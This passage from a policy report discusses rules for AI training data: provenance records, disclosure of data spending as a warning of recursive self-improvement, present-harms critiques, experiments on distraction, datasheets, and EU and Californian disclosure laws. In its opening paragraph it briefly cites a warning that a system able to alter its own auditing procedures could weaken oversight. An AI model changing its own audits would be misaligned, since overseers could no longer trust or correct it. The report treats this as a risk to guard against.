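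Hatta suggests that regulators could require complete reproducibility, so that someone else could rebuild a system from its recorded ingredients. This would be very expensive for a leading model, since even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained each took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. A cheaper rule would require companies to record which model made each set of data, what instructions it followed, which checks the data passed, and which later models were trained on it. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to change its own auditing procedures could make oversight less effective, so the records would need to be kept where the system could not alter them.

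### Spending on data as an early warning

Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of how much AI companies spend on data, and ask the companies to publish the figure. They suggest that outsiders could estimate part of it from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Data affects how capable a model is, they reason, so anyone forecasting AI progress needs to know how quickly the supply is growing. Disclosure could also give early warning of an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself depends partly on whether AI can make the data its successors need. Outsiders cannot see this, so on this argument companies should publish figures that would show it.

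The share of a company's budget that goes to data would give a rough idea of how much data matters. Under a standard economic assumption that Cunningham and colleagues use for other inputs, a company that spends well and puts 20 per cent of its budget into data would gain about 0.2 per cent in output from 1 per cent more data. If the company spends badly, the share still shows how much its managers believe data matters.

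The figure would also help measure a feedback loop that works through revenue instead of research. Better AI earns more money, which buys more data, which improves the AI. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in capability raised the supply of data by 5 per cent, and this in turn raised capability by 1 per cent. The loop would return a tenth of the original gain, far too little for it to sustain itself. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can yet supply real ones.

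Changes over time would be more useful than a single total, particularly if companies reported payments to people separately from the cost of AI-generated data.

| Change in a company's figures | What it might mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to people rise quickly while progress slows | Good data is getting harder to find | The company is entering fields where experts cost more |
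| Payments to people fall while progress continues | AI is replacing people as a source of data | The company is training on a competitor's outputs |
| Spending on AI-made data rises along with progress | AI-made data is driving the loop | Other improvements are driving progress |

Total spending could even fall as the loop got stronger. In the test of task-writing agents by Luo and colleagues, Kimi K3 made usable tasks for about $12 each. A company that replaced expensive experts with such an agent would seem to be investing less in data, and the cost would move into its compute budget. For an early warning, companies would therefore need to publish how much of their training data came from people and how much from AI, as well as what they paid for it.

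### What each argument requires

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) distinguishes a process that really takes off from faster AI research in which people still carry out some steps, which "already seems true today". None of the four arguments requires a takeoff.

| Argument | How much acceleration it requires | Data practice it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Control of inputs | None | Access to new records of the world, such as medical results and users' conversations |
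| Inheritance | None, only models that make data for later models | Checking data that models write or select, especially for post-training |
| Records | None for most of Hatta's problems; a modest acceleration for rules that quickly go out of date | Recording which model made each set of data and which models learned from it |
| Early warning | A real possibility of acceleration, even if it never happens | Publishing what companies spend on data and how much of it AI makes |

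A full explosion would weaken the argument about control. If AI could improve mainly through better software and data it generated itself, regulators who restricted access to human records would have little influence over how fast it improved. They might still affect what it learned about medicine or other work in the physical world.

A faster loop would mostly change when developers need to check for inherited faults and record where their data came from. A company whose models take months to train can still investigate a fault before many successors inherit it. If the loop sped up, people would have less time to investigate, and developers could no longer add records for data whose origin they had already lost track of.

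## The case for data rules that rests on present harms

Most people who want rules about training data point to harms that are already happening, without mentioning an intelligence explosion. A model that learns from prejudiced text can repeat the prejudice. People who put an article or a photograph online did not agree to let a company train on it, and the material may be private or under copyright. Data workers label examples and sort through violent or abusive text, often for low pay. Many who hold this view also say that talk of a singularity draws attention away from such harms, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

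### The expert panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, all leading researchers. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's two chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reports that the members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The members wanted researchers to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to problems they could act on sooner.

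The panel's list of nearer problems included privacy, machines that cannot explain their reasoning, criminals or hostile governments using AI, legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and machines that appear to have feelings. After quoting the panel's complaint about radical predictions, Thorstad names bias, transparency and distortions of the labour market as better-evidenced concerns. Only transparency is on both lists. Neither list mentions training data directly, though privacy and bias both depend on it.

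The panel's scepticism is weak evidence today. Horvitz and Selman report its opinion with little argument, and they describe a field whose researchers were somewhat disappointed by its progress, as few would be now. Some panel members also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was. Horvitz has since done some of that work as a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

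### Critics who put present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They had earlier written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of large language models.

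They objected that the call for a pause addressed none of the harms already under way. Their list of those harms began with the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft". They wanted regulators to make companies document and disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing outputs to have a say. They argued that describing AI as a powerful mind hides the responsibility of the people who build it.

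This reasoning holds whether or not AI progress accelerates, because if a company took people's work without permission, it has already done so. The statement's dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as hype is less convincing now that AI competes with experts in parts of mathematics and programming, but its demands about data do not depend on that dismissal.

The 2021 paper also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect data without keeping records, until there is too much to document afterwards. This debt builds up faster when developers let models write training data for later models.

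In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres go further and trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence to a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, which they trace in turn to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because testing requires a defined purpose. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for particular tasks.

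The argument about testing also applies to training data. A developer building a tool to transcribe Welsh can say what recordings the tool needs and check whether they represent Welsh speakers fairly. No comparable standard exists for a system with no defined purpose. The historical argument has less bearing on whether an explosion is possible. Even if the people who first hoped for one had objectionable motives, we could not infer from those motives how quickly research gets harder.

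Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar priorities through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the economy. New methods have to become products, and organisations then have to learn to use them. They think the benefits and risks come mainly when AI is deployed, so even if progress inside AI laboratories sped up sharply, that would not directly determine the effect on society.

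If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, then bias, worsening working conditions, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Astronomers' measurements did this for an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth.

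*AI as Normal Technology* says little about training data. Its most specific point is that AI companies have made exploitative deals with publishers, who cannot bargain collectively. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest compulsory negotiations overseen by a regulator, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They generally want governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its development, but they make an exception for transparency rules, which they count among the policies that would help no matter how AI turns out.

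Narayanan, a leading advocate of attending to ordinary harms, now defends the theory "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In a note that September, Narayanan denied that an explosion was close but called fully automated self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

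### Whether the singularity is a distraction

Critics describe several ways the distraction might work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that money and political attention go to dangers nobody can yet design rules for, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people define AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, research on present systems counts only when it also reduces those future risks. Research on faults that models inherit through data would then qualify, but research on data workers' pay would not, and specialists in such harms might lose their place in political discussions.

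The best test so far concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

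The table shows how headlines about threats to humanity changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. A negative number would support the claim that these headlines distract people from immediate harms.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause the harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
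| Whether AI could cause the harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Whether AI could cause the harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely the harm was within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely the harm was within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How serious the harm would be | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| How serious the harm would be | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

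The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass the usual statistical test by chance.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The published figures for June make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while in June people rated every statement, which may have reminded them of harms they would otherwise have overlooked. People in the experiments consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

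This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias, but weaker evidence about the effect of news coverage overall. A newspaper that prints an article about extinction may leave out one about data workers, and readers can't worry about a problem they haven't heard of. The experiment also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so it could not detect the effect of years of coverage.

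A survey of the public cannot show what happens to funding or legislation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI overlook documented harms.

The record of governments and funders is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with issues related to human extinction. The organisers said other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. But an American executive order issued days earlier covered bias, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, when concern about extinction was prominent, it gave the group $1.33 million over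 three years. None of this shows what governments and funders would have done if nobody had talked about extinction.

Thorstad argues that belief in a singularity helped to move charitable giving away from global health and development. If so, patients in poor countries may have lost the most from the shift, and it may not have reduced funding for research on biased data at all.

Experts' concerns are also spread across several risks rather than split between two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent, disinformation by 22.1 per cent and dangerous AI capabilities by 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so the experts did have preferences,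 but no single risk dominated.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on the disclosure of training data, and the next day he vetoed a much more famous bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The data bill became law even though the argument over catastrophe had dominated the news for months.

### Datasheets for training data

Documenting data began as a voluntary practice. *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018 by Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The dataset's makers would explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. They would also answer questions such as whether the people described in the data consented and how much the workers who collected it were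 paid.

A hospital choosing a model for diagnosing skin disease could learn from a datasheet that nearly all the training photographs showed pale skin. The dataset's makers might also notice the gap themselves while filling in the datasheet, which is why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to do it automatically. Filling in datasheets by hand is practical for a collection of photographs that people assembled over a year, but it would be much harder if AI agents made thousands of datasets a week.

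### What the disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models, which include all the leading language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

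According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. The Commission's template therefore asks developers to name large public datasets, say whether they licensed data or used customer data, and list the largest 10 per cent of the web domains they copied content from. A novelist can check whether a site that hosts pirated books is on the list, but not whether a particular novel was in the training text. The template asks for the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, so training data could grow a thousandfold without leaving that band.

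California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must describe their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also say whether they used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

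Nearly all of these questions stem from concerns about copyright, privacy and consumers' trust. The table compares the answers with the information that someone persuaded by the arguments from an intelligence explosion would want.

| Information needed | European public summary | Californian statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which model made each set of synthetic data | Models used, but not set by set | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
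| Instructions the model followed, and checks on its output | Not required | Only a general account of cleaning and processing |
| Which later models learned from the data | Not required | Not required |
| Share of the data that AI made | Not required | Not required |
| Spending on data | Not required | Not required |
| Training data of models used only inside a company | Generally outside the duty | Outside the law |

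The last gap may matter most for a feedback loop, because companies can use their best models for research for months before releasing them. However, European regulators can see more than the public, because developers must give them documentation on request about where training data came from and how the developers selected it. This documentation could include some of the missing information about synthetic data.

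The Act's preamble includes a related danger, models "training other models," in a list of possible large-scale risks. But it deals with these risks under separate duties for the most capable models and does not link them to the public summary of training data.

The laws also leave out much of what critics focused on present harms want. Neither requires developers to publish what data workers earn or how the work affects them, although datasheets have included a question about pay since 2018. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that people on both sides support transparency and independent audits, but that the American federal government had taken no concrete action on either (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

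The two sets of concerns can still conflict. A developer that faces complaints about copyright and privacy can replace human writing with text from its own models. This might satisfy some writers, though others would object that those models had learned from their work. Each new model would also learn more from its predecessors, so a rule that simply rewarded developers for using less human text could make inherited faults more likely.
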